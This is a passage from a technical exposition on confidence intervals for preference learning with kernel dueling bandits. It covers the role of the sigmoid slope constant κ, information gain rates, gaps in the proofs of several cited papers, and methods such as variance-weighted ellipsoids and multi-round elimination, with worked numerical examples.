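Let d = ŵ − w\* be the error in the weights. For each compared pair, the mean value theorem gives

s(ŵ·ψᵢ) − s(w\*·ψᵢ) = aᵢ(d·ψᵢ),

where aᵢ is the average slope of the sigmoid between the true and the fitted utility difference. Every such slope is at least 1/κ, provided that both differences lie in the range used to define κ. Therefore

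d·(g(ŵ) − g(w\*)) = Σ aᵢ(d·ψᵢ)² + λ‖d‖² ≥ (1/κ)‖d‖²_V,

where ‖d‖²_V = dᵀVd. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most ‖d‖_V · ‖g(ŵ) − g(w\*)‖_{V⁻¹}. Dividing both sides by ‖d‖_V gives

‖d‖_V ≤ κ‖g(ŵ) − g(w\*)‖_{V⁻¹}.

When one item is much more likely to be preferred than the other, the sigmoid is flat, so a large error in utility barely changes the gradient. The proof therefore has to allow for errors up to κ times as large, which widens the bound.

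To return to probabilities, we use the fact that the sigmoid's slope is never more than L. For any pair z, including one that nobody has compared,

|s(ŵ·ψ(z)) − s(w\*·ψ(z))| ≤ L|d·ψ(z)| ≤ L‖d‖_V · ‖ψ(z)‖_{V⁻¹}.

The last factor equals σ(z)/√(λκ), which is how the kernel standard deviation enters the bound. Substituting the earlier inequalities gives an error of at most

[LB + (L/2)√((2κ/λ)(γ + log(1/δ)))] σ(z).

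The expression in square brackets is exactly a quarter of β.

The proof bounds the error in utility using the smallest slope, 1/κ, then converts it into an error in probability using the largest slope, L. This introduces a factor of κL, which is 2.4 when utility differences reach 2 and about 5,500 when they reach 10. More recent bounds reduce this factor by using the slope at each comparison.

### Keeping the fit inside the ball

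The extra factor of 4 in β comes from how Pásztor and colleagues handle fitted functions whose norm exceeds B. The assumption ‖f‖ ≤ B limits only the true utility differences. If item A wins all ten comparisons with item B, the fitted difference is 1.63. The pair kernel of (A, B) with itself is 1, so the fitted function's norm is also 1.63, which is too large if the norm bound B is 1. The slope between the fitted and the true difference could then be below 1/κ.

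In their appendix, Pásztor and colleagues replace ŵ with a *projected* estimate, the weight vector of length at most B whose value of g is closest to g(ŵ) in the V⁻¹ norm. After ten straight wins, the projection lowers the estimated difference from 1.63 to 1 and the predicted win probability from 84% to 73%.

Since w\* also has length at most B, the projected estimate's value of g is at least as close to g(ŵ) as g(w\*) is. By the triangle inequality, that value is at most twice as far from g(w\*) as g(ŵ) is. The projection therefore doubles the bound, to half of β. The other factor of 2 arises because the formal theorem covers every function in a confidence set around the projected estimate. Half of β is enough for an interval around the projected estimate alone.

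Pásztor and colleagues skip the projection in their experiments, and in the main text they assume that the fit has norm at most B. Users can check this assumption by computing the norm, √(αᵀKα). If the norm is at most B, the proof supports intervals a quarter as wide as those in the theorem, but if it is larger, the proof does not cover the unprojected fit.

A simpler solution is to minimise the loss only over functions of norm at most B. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, do this for linear utilities. The gradient may then be nonzero at the fit, but a small step from the fit towards w\* cannot reduce the loss, because the whole path lies within the allowed set. This gives

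d·(g(ŵ) − g(w\*)) ≤ d·(Σ εᵢψᵢ − λw\*),

and the rest of the proof goes through as before. The argument uses only inner products, so it also works for kernels. With this fit, a quarter of β is always enough.

### The range of κ

The slope bound in the proof holds only if κ is defined over every possible utility difference. Pásztor and colleagues define κ over differences up to B, but differences within a pair can reach 2B, because the pair kernel of a pair with itself can be as large as 4. For kernels that are never negative, such as the squared-exponential kernel, this value is at most 2, so a range of √2·B is enough. If B = 1, κ is 5.1 for the paper's range, 6.4 for √2·B, and 9.5 for 2B.

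Other recent papers use the full range of possible utility differences. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes rewards between −B and B and takes the smallest slope over differences from −2B to 2B. Deb and colleagues likewise take the smallest slope over all possible utility differences.

The error in the paper is harmless for small B. The half-width βσ grows at most in proportion to κ, so correcting κ when B = 1 widens the interval by a factor of at most 1.9. The theorem's β is 4 times larger than necessary, or 2 times with the projection, so the intervals remain valid. But when B = 5, the correction raises κ from 150 to 22,000, which is far more than the excess in β can cover. The intervals might still contain the true values, but this proof no longer guarantees it.

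### From ten comparisons to ten thousand

We now compute the interval for (A, B) in the running example, with λ = 1, B = 1, κ = 9.52 and δ = 0.05. When all n comparisons are between A and B, half the observed log-determinant is ½ log(1 + n/9.52). The table uses this value in place of the maximum γ.

| Comparisons of A with B | Half the log-determinant | β | σ | Half-width βσ | A quarter of βσ | Hoeffding half-width |
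|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 5.0 | 0.70 | 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 1.22 | 5.5 | 0.29 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 2.33 | 6.0 | 0.097 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 3.48 | 6.6 | 0.031 | 0.20 | 0.051 | 0.014 |

After ten comparisons, the theorem gives a half-width of 3.5, so the interval rules out no probability between 0 and 1. Even a quarter of that, 0.87, would rule out nothing around the predicted win probability of 71%. After 10,000 comparisons, the half-width is 0.20, which makes the interval about 15 times as wide as a plain Hoeffding interval around A's share of wins. With the maximum γ for these three options, the half-width would be 0.24.

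The gap between the Hoeffding interval and the theorem's has several causes. Starting from Hoeffding's 0.0136 after 10,000 comparisons:

- Making the interval valid at all sample sizes raises the half-width to 0.018.
- Allowing for the worst possible slope multiplies it by κL = 2.4, giving 0.043.
- Allowing for the bias from the penalty adds 0.008, giving 0.051.
- The extra factor of 4 in β brings it to 0.20.

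Most of the extra width therefore comes from the constants in the proof. A ball-constrained fit removes the factor of 4 without weakening the guarantee.

The Hoeffding interval also assumes less about preferences. It requires independent labels with the same win probability, but no kernel, norm bound or link function. It is the better choice for someone who wants only the win probability of one heavily compared pair.

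### What the extra width buys

A Hoeffding interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If a researcher checks the interval after every label and stops as soon as it lies above 50%, the chance of a false conclusion can exceed 5%. The kernel bound remains valid under such checks, and also when the researcher chooses the next pair based on earlier results. If the choice of comparisons does not depend on the labels, Kayal and colleagues obtain a narrower interval with nearly the same proof.

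But for a single pair, we can apply the self-normalised inequality directly to A's share of wins, without a kernel. The inequality holds at all sample sizes, and it gives the half-width of 0.018 above.

Covering many pairs doesn't require a kernel either, if each pair has enough comparisons of its own. Dividing δ by a million makes Hoeffding intervals hold for a million pairs at once. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the half-width is still only 0.030, but this requires ten billion labels in total.

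The kernel adds information about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose a new option D is close to A on the line, and annotators have compared A with B 10,000 times but have never seen D. A Hoeffding interval for D against B would have no data. The kernel bound gives the following half-widths.

| Pair | Similarity of the new option to A | Half-width βσ | A quarter of βσ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B), compared 10,000 times | – | 0.20 | 0.051 |
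| (D, B), D at position 0.01 | 0.99993 | 0.21 | 0.053 |
| (D, B), D at position 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| (C, B), C at position 2 | 0.0625 | 6.5 | 1.6 |

If D is almost identical to A, D's interval is nearly as narrow as A's. At a similarity of 0.993, the theorem's interval is too wide to be very useful, but the quarter-width version still narrows the win probability to within 15 percentage points. For C, the bound is valid but gives no information.

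More comparisons of A with B eventually widen the intervals for other pairs, because β keeps growing with the log-determinant while σ for a pair such as (C, B) cannot fall below a fixed level. Under the anytime guarantee, all the intervals computed so far contain the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, so their intersection does too. A user can therefore keep the narrowest range established at any stage.

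The interval for D depends heavily on the assumed norm bound, which limits how far the utilities of A and D can differ. If D contains an error that lowers its utility by 2, the assumption that the norm is at most 1 is false. The interval for D against B can then miss the true win probability, no matter how many times annotators compare A with B.

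## How many comparisons does it take to narrow the interval?

If annotators compare the same pair n times, its σ falls roughly as 1/√n. Across all pairs, the half-width βσ shrinks at a rate that depends on how many separate things there are to learn, which the information gain γ measures.

### Counting directions

Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the eigenvalues of K, the matrix of pair-kernel values among n comparisons. Each eigenvector stands for a direction, a combination of utility differences that the comparisons measure jointly, and its eigenvalue is the weight of data behind it. The log-determinant splits into one term per direction:

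½ log det(I + K/(λκ)) = ½ log(1 + μ₁/(λκ)) + … + ½ log(1 + μₙ/(λκ)).

The product λκ acts as a noise level. A direction whose eigenvalue is far below λκ adds almost nothing, while one whose eigenvalue is far above it adds a term that grows only logarithmically with the amount of data.

In the running example, with λκ = 9.52, ten thousand comparisons of A with B give a single nonzero eigenvalue and a sum of 3.5. Splitting them equally among the three pairs of A, B and C adds a second nonzero eigenvalue and raises the sum to 6.4. This is about the largest sum possible with 10,000 comparisons of three options, so γ is about 6.4. With m options there are at most m − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, because m utilities have only m − 1 independent differences.

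The name comes from a Bayesian interpretation. If the utilities followed a Gaussian process and the noise were Gaussian with variance λκ, the sum would equal the mutual information between the utility differences and the observations.

The effective dimension, the sum of μᵢ/(μᵢ + λκ), is a more literal count of directions. An eigenvalue μᵢ ten times the noise level λκ counts as 0.91 of a direction, and one a tenth of the noise level counts as 0.09. The effective dimension and the information gain agree up to logarithmic factors, and *Relative Information Gain and Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) relates the effective dimension to the derivative of the information gain with respect to the noise level.

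### Why σ has to fall

A comparison made where σ is large adds a lot to the log-determinant, and γ caps the total. So σ cannot stay large for long at the pairs that annotators compare. Writing σᵢ₋₁(zᵢ) for the kernel standard deviation of the i-th pair just before its comparison, the exact statement is

σ₀²(z₁) + σ₁²(z₂) + … + σₙ₋₁²(zₙ) ≤ Cγ, where C = 8/log(1 + 4/(λκ)).

The proof takes three steps.

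1. Add the comparisons one at a time. The standard formula for the determinant of a matrix with one extra row and column, the Schur complement, shows that the i-th comparison multiplies det(I + K/(λκ)) by 1 + σᵢ₋₁²(zᵢ)/(λκ). The logarithms of these factors therefore add up to the log-determinant, which is at most 2γ.
2. The pair kernel of a pair with itself is at most 4, so σ² is too. Between 0 and 4/(λκ), the curve log(1 + u) lies above the straight line joining its endpoints. Hence σ² is at most 4 log(1 + σ²/(λκ))/log(1 + 4/(λκ)).
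3. Sum this over the comparisons and insert the total from the first step.

For λκ = 9.52, C is 22.8. Over the first ten comparisons of A with B, the left-hand side is 7.1 and the right-hand side, using the observed log-determinant in place of γ, is 8.2.

The lemma covers only the pairs that annotators compared. To cover every pair, Kayal and colleagues always compare the pair with the largest σ. New data never raise σ, so after n comparisons no pair has a larger σ than any of the chosen pairs had at its turn. The largest remaining σ² is then at most the average of the terms in the sum, which gives

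σ(z) ≤ √(Cγ/n) for every pair z.

The anytime multiplier β grows like √γ, so the anytime half-width is of order γ/√n. If β did not depend on γ, the half-width would be of order √(γ/n).

### How fast the information gain grows

For a linear kernel, where utility is a weighted sum of d features, K has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to at most 4n. The log-determinant is largest when these eigenvalues are all equal, so γ is at most (d/2) log(1 + 4n/(dλκ)). With 32 features and 10,000 comparisons, this bound is 78.

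Other kernels have infinitely many directions, so we need to know how many of them rise above the noise. Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026), in *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, bound this number by splitting the kernel into two parts. The first has about M^d directions, obtained from a grid with M + 1 points along each of the d axes. The second is a small remainder. If it has size ε² at each point, the effective dimension is at most of order M^d + nε²/(λκ).

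For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν, whose functions have roughly ν derivatives, ε falls like M^(−ν). A finer grid raises the first term and lowers the second, and they balance when M is of order n^(1/(2ν+d)). The effective dimension and the information gain are then both of order n^(d/(2ν+d)). For the squared-exponential kernel, the remainder falls faster than exponentially in M, so a much coarser grid is enough.

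| Kernel | Information gain γ, up to constants | Anytime half-width, γ/√n | Half-width if β did not contain γ, √(γ/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | d log n | d log n/√n | √(d log n/n) |
| Squared-exponential | (log n)^(d+1)/(log log n)^d | (log n)^(d+1)/√n, or slightly less | √((log n)^(d+1)/n), or slightly less |
| Matérn | n^(d/(2ν+d)) | n^(d/(2ν+d) − 1/2) | n^(−ν/(2ν+d)) |

Janz and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds for the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels, so no sharper analysis can improve those two rates. Earlier derivations got the right exponents, but they assumed that the kernel's eigenfunctions share a common upper bound. Janz and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, nobody had verified this assumption for either kernel, and that the source usually cited for it deals with eigenfunctions of a different operator.

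These rates omit constants that depend on d and matter a lot in high dimensions. With d = 32 and no constant in front, the squared-exponential expression exceeds n until n reaches about 10^45. Since γ never grows faster than n, the rate alone gives no information about a data set of a million comparisons.

### Pairs have the same rates as single options

A general-purpose Matérn kernel on the concatenated features would give 2d in place of d, because a pair of options has 2d coordinates. The pair kernel gives d because it represents only differences of a function of d coordinates.

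Kayal and colleagues justify the shared rate with Pásztor and colleagues' result that the pair kernel's eigenvalues are exactly twice those of k. That result requires the eigenfunctions to average to zero, which they don't for uncentred Matérn kernels. A short argument gives the same rate without this assumption. For any two feature vectors φ and φ', the matrix (φ − φ')(φ − φ')ᵀ is at most 2φφᵀ + 2φ'φ'ᵀ in the positive semidefinite order, so the log-determinant from n comparisons is no larger than the one from 2n direct ratings at half the noise level. This changes the constants but not the exponent.

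Annotators could instead compare every option with the same fixed opponent. The pair-kernel matrix then matches the ordinary similarity matrix in all but one direction, so comparisons lose at most one direction relative to ratings.

### Matérn kernels and 32-dimensional embeddings

The restaurant embeddings in Pásztor and colleagues' experiment have 32 dimensions. With ν = 2.5, a common choice of smoothness, the information gain γ for embeddings of that size grows like n^(32/37), or n^0.865, though the experiment itself may use another kernel. Ten times as many comparisons raise γ by a factor of 7.3, which means that most new comparisons still add information about new directions instead of refining the estimates along old ones.

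The anytime half-width γ/√n is then of order n^0.365, so it grows with more data. It shrinks only when the exponent d/(2ν + d) − 1/2 is negative, which requires d < 2ν, or at most four dimensions when ν = 2.5.

Without γ in the multiplier, the half-width would fall like n^(−2.5/37), and halving it would take 2^(2 + d/ν) = 2^14.8, or about 28,500, times as much data. A factor of about 7,100 comes from the grid, because halving the remainder ε takes about 1.32 times as many grid points along each of the 32 axes. The remaining factor of 4 comes from halving the effect of label noise.

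A better method would not avoid this data requirement for numerical ratings. Kayal and colleagues cite a lower bound by Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher showing that, with Gaussian noise, finding an option within ε of the best takes at least on the order of (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) observations. Halving ε therefore again multiplies the data by 28,500. Kayal and colleagues compare this bound only informally with pairwise labels, whose noise has a different distribution.

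Narrowing the interval can take fewer comparisons than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, the rates assume that the options fill a region of the full 32-dimensional space. If the embeddings all lie in a four-dimensional subspace, the Matérn kernel on that subspace has d = 4, and the factor drops from 28,500 to 12. Second, the list of options may be finite. The experiment has 275 restaurants and hence at most 274 directions, so γ grows only logarithmically once the annotators' comparisons have covered them all.

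Second, the claim that the anytime guarantee never narrows assumes a fixed penalty λ. Raising λ shrinks the noise term in β and pushes weak directions below the noise level, but it also increases σ and the bias. If λ grows in proportion to γ, the anytime half-width falls like n^(−ν/(2ν+2d)) for every ν and d. Whitehouse and colleagues used a penalty that grows with the planned number of observations to prove that a standard optimisation method converges for Matérn kernels. A growing penalty hardly helps in the 32-dimensional example, because halving the half-width would take about 200 million times as much data.

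### A bound for comparisons chosen without looking at the labels

The √γ in the anytime multiplier comes from bounding the noise in all directions at once. For a single pair z, only the noise that affects the prediction at z matters. Kayal and colleagues use this to drop γ. If the choice of comparisons does not depend on the labels, their theorem says that for any one pair, with probability at least 1 − δ,

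|s(ĥ(z)) − s(h(z))| ≤ βσ(z), where β = L(B + ½√((2κ/λ) log(2/δ))).

The guarantee with the smaller multiplier covers only one pair at one sample size. Covering more pairs increases β slowly, since δ appears only inside a logarithm. With λ = 1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, β is 1.30 for one pair and 2.31 for all 37,675 pairs of 275 restaurants.

The gain is small when there are few directions. After 10,000 comparisons of A with B, the half-width is 0.040, compared with 0.051 for the quarter-width anytime interval around a ball-constrained fit. After ten comparisons, the half-width is 0.91, slightly larger than the other interval's 0.87.

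With 32 linear features the difference becomes large. If annotators always compare the pair with the largest σ, the variance-sum lemma gives the number of comparisons that guarantees a half-width of 0.1. That number is about 550,000 for the fixed-design formula and about 31 million for the quarter-width anytime interval. Halving the half-width again, to 0.05, takes about five times as much data in both cases, a much smaller factor than for the Matérn kernel.

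Choosing pairs one at a time by their σ still counts as a fixed design, because σ does not depend on the labels. The design is no longer fixed if someone uses the labels to retune the kernel's length scale along the way or to decide when to stop.

Much reward-model data satisfies the condition, because developers often choose all the prompts and answers before labelling begins. The condition fails when developers pool several batches and the later answers come from a language model trained on the earlier labels.

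### A gap in the proof

The theorem's proof has a step that does not follow. In the notation of the anytime proof, where aᵢ is the average slope of the sigmoid between the true and the fitted utility difference, the noise contributes

c₁ε₁ + … + cₙεₙ, with cᵢ = ψ(z)ᵀG⁻¹ψᵢ and G = λI + Σ aᵢψᵢψᵢᵀ,

to the error in the utility difference at z. Kayal and colleagues show that the vector of coefficients has length at most √(κ/λ)·σ(z). They then apply a standard bound for weighted sums of independent noise, which requires the coefficients to be constants. But each aᵢ depends on the fit, and the fit depends on the labels. The coefficients and the noise are therefore not independent, even when the choice of pairs is.

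The sum can be much larger when the coefficients depend on the errors. Suppose 100 errors are each +½ or −½ with equal chance, and each is multiplied by a coefficient of size 0.1. With constant coefficients, the sum stays within 1.36 of zero with probability at least 95%. If each coefficient instead had the same sign as its error, the sum would always be 5. The dependence through G is far weaker, since a single label moves the fit only slightly, but a proof still has to bound its effect.

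Kernel ridge regression, from which Kayal and colleagues adapt the argument, does not have this problem because its coefficients depend only on the observed points and the penalty. The gap is also harmless when all comparisons are of the same pair, because the noise term is then the sum of the errors divided by a single number that is at least (n + λκ)/κ whatever the labels are. With several directions, G can also change how noise in one direction affects the prediction in another, and a lower bound on G does not limit this effect.

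One fallback is to bound the noise in all directions at once, as in the anytime proof, but this brings back a factor of about the square root of the effective dimension, which is most of what the theorem was meant to remove.

A second, smaller problem is that a fitted difference can lie outside the range that defines κ. The anytime proof has the same problem, and restricting the fit to functions of norm at most B fixes it there. The restriction doesn't fix this proof, because the expression for the error above requires the gradient to be exactly zero at the fit, and at a restricted fit it may not be zero.

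The theorem's interval may well still hold, because replacing every slope by the worst case leaves a lot of slack. But there appears to be no published correction, so for pairwise labels with a general kernel, the √(γ/n) half-width is a plausible conjecture.

### How the linear case closes the gap

In *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020) had already dealt with the label-dependent term for linear utilities. They fit the model without a penalty and split the matrix G into the Fisher information H and the difference E = G − H. H uses the link derivatives at the true utilities, so it does not depend on the labels.

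The part of the error that involves only H has constant coefficients, so a standard inequality applies. The part that involves E is small if the fit is already close to the truth at the compared pairs. Let D be the largest error in utility among those pairs. Applying the bound to each of them in turn gives an inequality of the form

D ≤ (noise term) + r·D.

If r is less than 1, solving for D shows that D is small, so the effect of E at every other pair is also small. The resulting half-width for a utility difference has no factor of √d. It is 3.5√(ψ(z)ᵀH⁻¹ψ(z))·√(log(2(2 + m)/δ)), where m is the number of distinct pairs compared.

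The requirement that r be small is a *burn-in condition*, meaning that the comparisons must already give a fairly precise estimate for every compared pair. For each i, ψᵢᵀH⁻¹ψᵢ must be at most 1/(d + log(6(2 + m)/δ)). These quantities, weighted by the link derivatives, add up to d. Each link derivative is at most ¼, so the largest quantity is at least 4d/n. For 32 features, 1,000 distinct pairs and δ = 0.05, the condition therefore requires at least 5,600 comparisons, and more if some of them are lopsided. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) restates the theorem with a stricter condition, which raises the minimum to about 550,000.

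Extending the same argument to the kernel version would naturally mean replacing d with the effective dimension, whose square would then have to be below roughly n/4. For data spread over the whole space, a Matérn kernel with a fixed penalty can meet this condition at large n only if d is less than 2ν, which is exactly when the anytime interval narrows anyway. The extension fails in the 32-dimensional example, where the fixed-design bound would make the most difference. Jun and colleagues note that a penalised version could do without the burn-in, but its bound would have an extra factor of √d, which would make it no better than the anytime bound.

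### Is the cost of adaptive collection real?

The extra √γ in the anytime bound could come from a loose proof, or it could be unavoidable when earlier labels guide the choice of the next comparison. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi posed this as an open problem in 2021, for numerical observations.

The first lower bounds were inconclusive. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) proved one for linear regression by averaging the error over randomly drawn parameters, since the worst case is at least as bad as the average. With a fixed number of features, however, γ grows only like log n, so this result cannot distinguish √γ from an ordinary logarithmic factor. In 2023, Tor Lattimore showed that the √γ factor is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem, on a domain that grows with n, but he did not prove this for the original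 version.

In *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (November 2026), Hu and Simchi-Levi built a kernel and a sampling rule for which any valid multiplier of σ must be at least a constant times B + (R/√ρ)√γ, where R is the noise level and ρ is the ridge penalty. This lower bound matches the existing upper bound up to constants, so the upper bound can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor.

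Each input in the construction has two coordinates, and the kernel adds a linear function of the first to a smooth periodic function of the second. The second coordinate cycles 20 times through about n/20 evenly spaced points, on a schedule fixed in advance. The first coordinate is a weighted sum of the noise in earlier observations. Part of the noise then looks like a linear trend, and the regression fits it as one. Each such effect is tiny, but the effects add up over all the directions of the periodic part. At a test point chosen in advance, the error exceeds the stated multiple of σ with probability at least 6/11.

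So any guarantee that covers all kernels and all ways of collecting data must include √γ, though narrower intervals may be possible in particular cases. The result concerns numerical observations with Gaussian noise, and Hu and Simchi-Levi say that the question remains open for Matérn or squared-exponential kernels alone. Their sampling rule also calculates the noise in each past observation from the true function, which is unknown when collecting real comparisons. A rule that picks promising or uncertain pairs may distort the fit much less, but proving a narrower interval for it would require analyzing that specific rule. Methods that collect comparisons in rounds avoid the problem by building each interval only from labels that were not used to choose that round's pairs.

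## Can the cost of lopsided comparisons be avoided?

The kernel bounds described so far apply the worst-case constant κ to every comparison, however close the match. Their half-width is proportional to κ, so the number of comparisons needed for a given width grows with κ². If utilities lie between −5 and 5, these bounds require about 30 million times as many comparisons for an evenly matched pair as they would if we knew in advance that the pair was evenly matched.

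Part of the loss from lopsided comparisons is unavoidable. Estimating the utility difference between two options to within 0.5, at the 95% level, takes about 60 comparisons if the options are nearly equal, but about 340,000 if their utilities differ by 10. No analysis can reduce these numbers, but one can loosen its confidence bounds only for the lopsided comparisons that annotators actually make.

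### Weighting each comparison by its own slope

Since a label's variance is the link derivative wᵢ of its pair, the noise Σ εᵢψᵢ has covariance Σ wᵢψᵢψᵢᵀ. This suggests measuring errors with

H = λI + Σ wᵢψᵢψᵢᵀ

instead of the matrix V, which gives all comparisons equal weight. Faury and colleagues made this work for linear utilities by changing two steps of the proof.

The betting argument has to change first. Earlier, each comparison contributed a discount of ⅛(u·ψᵢ)² in the exponent of the gambler's fortune in direction u. To get H, the discount has to be wᵢ(u·ψᵢ)², which is much smaller for lopsided pairs and is only guaranteed to be large enough when |u·ψᵢ| is at most 1. Suppose the weaker option in a pair wins once in 1,000 comparisons, and the gambler bets on an upset with u·ψᵢ = 5. The bet multiplies the fortune by 1.14 on average, but the discount divides it by only 1.025. The fortune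 therefore grows on average, so Ville's inequality no longer applies. Restricting the bets to a bounded set of directions fixes this, but adds a term proportional to the number of features, d, to the bound.

The other change is to the step from gradients to weights, where the old proof replaced every slope with 1/κ. The sigmoid's slope never changes at a rate greater than the slope itself, a property called self-concordance. The average slope aᵢ between the true and fitted differences is therefore at least wᵢ/(1 + |d·ψᵢ|), where d·ψᵢ is the error in the fitted difference. For example, if a pair is evenly matched but the fit puts the difference at 10, the average slope is 0.05, although the slope at 10 is only 0.000045. With utilities between −5 and 5, the error cannot exceed 20, so this step introduces a factor of at most 21 instead of 22,000.

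κ still comes back in a smaller term. We convert an error in utility into an error in probability by multiplying by the slope at the pair in question, but we know that slope only approximately, which leaves a remainder proportional to the squared error. Summed over T comparisons chosen by a learning algorithm, the remainders come to about κd²(log T)² in *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2022), up to a factor that depends on the norm bound. The main term grows like √T.

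### From d features to a kernel

A kernel can have infinitely many features, in which case a term proportional to d, the number of features, makes the bound infinite. *Neural Logistic Bandits* (2025) avoids this by tracking a single number, the H⁻¹ norm of the noise, as each comparison arrives. It then applies Freedman's inequality, which bounds a one-dimensional sum using its variance, so d does not appear explicitly in the bound.

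*Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (Metelli, Drago and Mussi, 2025) uses the same inequality for functions in an RKHS. Its confidence set measures each candidate function f with its own matrix H(f), built from the slopes that f implies. This is equivalent to replacing the kernel with √w(z₁) · k(z₁, z₂) · √w(z₂), where w(z) is the slope at pair z. The kernel value of a pair with itself is therefore multiplied by w(z), which is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.000045 for a pair whose utilities differ by 10. Because H(f) changes from one candidate to the next, the set has no simple shape, and it is hard to find the highest prediction in it.

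In a 2026 revision of their paper, Akhavan and colleagues obtain an ordinary ellipsoid by splitting the directions into two groups. The data outweigh the penalty in at most 3γ directions, so the inequality for linear utilities applies to these with 3γ in place of d. In the remaining directions, the penalty dominates and V and H differ by at most a constant factor, so the older inequality for V is good enough.

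Their theorem assumes feature vectors of length at most 1, a norm bound b and a penalty λ ≥ 1. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−y), the noise in the H⁻¹ norm is at most

r = √λ + (78γ + 4y)/√λ + √(18γ + 6y)

at all sample sizes, where γ is half the log-determinant of I + V₀/λ and V₀ = Σ ψᵢψᵢᵀ. Theorem 3.1 turns this into a bound on the weights. With u = r/√λ + b,

‖ŵ − w\*‖_H ≤ ω, where ω = u(6 + 2u³)√λ.

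The inequality holds whether H contains the true slopes or the fitted ones, so a user can compute the bound from the fitted slopes. The weight vectors within ω of ŵ form the *variance-weighted ellipsoid*, which is narrow in directions with many close comparisons and wide in directions with few or lopsided ones. The error in the utility difference of any pair z is at most ω√(ψ(z)ᵀH⁻¹ψ(z)), a formula that does not contain κ.

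### What the ellipsoid costs

The theorem replaces an exponential in the norm bound with a fourth power, but its constants are large. Pair features can have length 2, so we must halve them and double the weights, which makes b = 2B. For B = 1, u is then always above 3 and ω above 180.

For an evenly matched pair whose pair kernel with itself is 1, the half-width in probability is ω/(2√n). Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 24 billion comparisons with the best choice of λ. The quarter-width interval that includes κ reaches 0.051 after 10,000 comparisons. By the same calculation, the ellipsoid becomes the narrower of the two only at about B = 8, where κ is nearly nine million.

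Akhavan and colleagues say that more cumbersome proofs would give much better constants, and the theorem works with any valid bound on the noise, including the one by Metelli and colleagues. The powers of b are harder to remove. Akhavan and colleagues compare the two methods by *regret*, the total amount by which the options chosen during learning fall short of the best option. The main term of their regret bound contains (1 + b)⁶, compared with (1 + b)² for the less convenient set. With b = 2, these factors are 729 and 9. One advantage of their version is that its information gain also weights each comparison by its slope, so lopsided comparisons add little to it.

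### Discarding poor options

Kayal and colleagues keep the worst-case constant but arrange for the worst case to be mild. Their procedure, Multi-Round Learning from Preference-based Feedback (MR-LPF), divides a budget of T comparisons into rounds. The first round has √T comparisons, and each later one has the square root of T times the previous length. For T = 10,000 the lengths are 100, 1,000, 3,163 and 5,625, with 112 comparisons left for a last round. Each round goes as follows:

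1. Compare the two remaining options with the largest σ, update σ, and repeat until the round ends. σ uses only the comparisons of this round.
2. Fit the preference function to the labels of this round alone.
3. Remove option x if, against some remaining x', even the upper end of the interval for x's win probability is below 50%.

If the intervals are valid, the best option always survives, because its true win probability is never below ½. Any two other survivors x and x' must be nearly evenly matched. Since x passed the test against x', the predicted probability that x beats x' plus βσ is at least ½, so the true probability is at least ½ − 2βσ. The same holds with the options swapped, so the true probability that x beats x' is at most ½ + 2βσ.

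Once 2βσ is at most ¼ for every pair, all win probabilities among the survivors lie between ¼ and ¾. The derivative of the link function is then at least 3/16, so its reciprocal is at most 16/3. From the second round on, the procedure therefore replaces κ with 6 in both σ and β.

The first round must still use the original κ. Since β and the bound on σ both grow like √κ, the length of the first round has to grow like κ². The first round's length is only √T, so T₀, the smallest budget for which the argument works, grows like κ⁴. With λ = 1, B = 1 and a 95% guarantee, the formula gives a T₀ of about 3.5 billion for three options and about 3.6 trillion for 275 options with 32 linear features. Raising B to 5 for the same 275 options increases T₀ to about 10^26.

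Most of this comes from fixing the first round at √T. Since σ doesn't depend on the labels, one could instead continue the first round until 2βσ reaches ¼. That would take about 1.9 million comparisons for the 275 options with B = 1.

Kayal and colleagues state a regret bound without κ for budgets above T₀, but their sum wrongly applies the last round's multiplier to every round. The options compared in round 2 are those that survived round 1, whose interval widths depend on κ. The correct sum includes a term of order κ√(γT) from round 2, so κ still multiplies √T. Making the second round as long as the first fixes this. The regret of round 2 is then at most of order √T for any κ, and all later rounds use intervals whose widths contain 6 rather than κ.

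### The slope at the fitted difference

Another problem with the 6 is that the confidence bound depends on both the true and the fitted utility differences, but the elimination rule limits only the true ones among the survivors. Each new round starts without labels, so nothing keeps its fitted differences within the same limits.

Suppose an option has a 75% chance of beating another, their pair kernel is 1, and it wins ten comparisons in a row. With λ = 0.05, the value Kayal and colleagues used in their experiments, the fitted difference is 3.9, while the true difference is 1.1. The average slope of the logistic function between these two values is 0.082, so the constant would have to be 12. An error this large is unlikely at the end of a long round, but the proof has to rule it out.

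A larger constant closes this gap with little loss. If fitted differences stay within 10, the average slope is never below 1/36, so 36 can replace 6. If they stay within 2, the constant is 7. The intervals in each round also use the fixed-design formula, whose proof has the separate gap described earlier. The elimination argument also works with the anytime bound, though it brings in the extra √γ.

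### Confidence sets defined by the loss

Slopes entered the proofs because they described the confidence set by a distance between weight vectors. One can instead keep every function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one does. Write 𝓛(f) for the log-loss of f, summed over all labels and without a penalty. The set contains

all f with ‖f‖ ≤ B and 𝓛(f) ≤ min 𝓛 + r,

where the minimum is over functions of norm at most B. The interval for a pair runs from the smallest to the largest win probability that any function in the set predicts. Its definition contains neither σ nor κ. The loss itself rises steeply where comparisons were close and slowly where they were lopsided, so the weighting by slope happens automatically.

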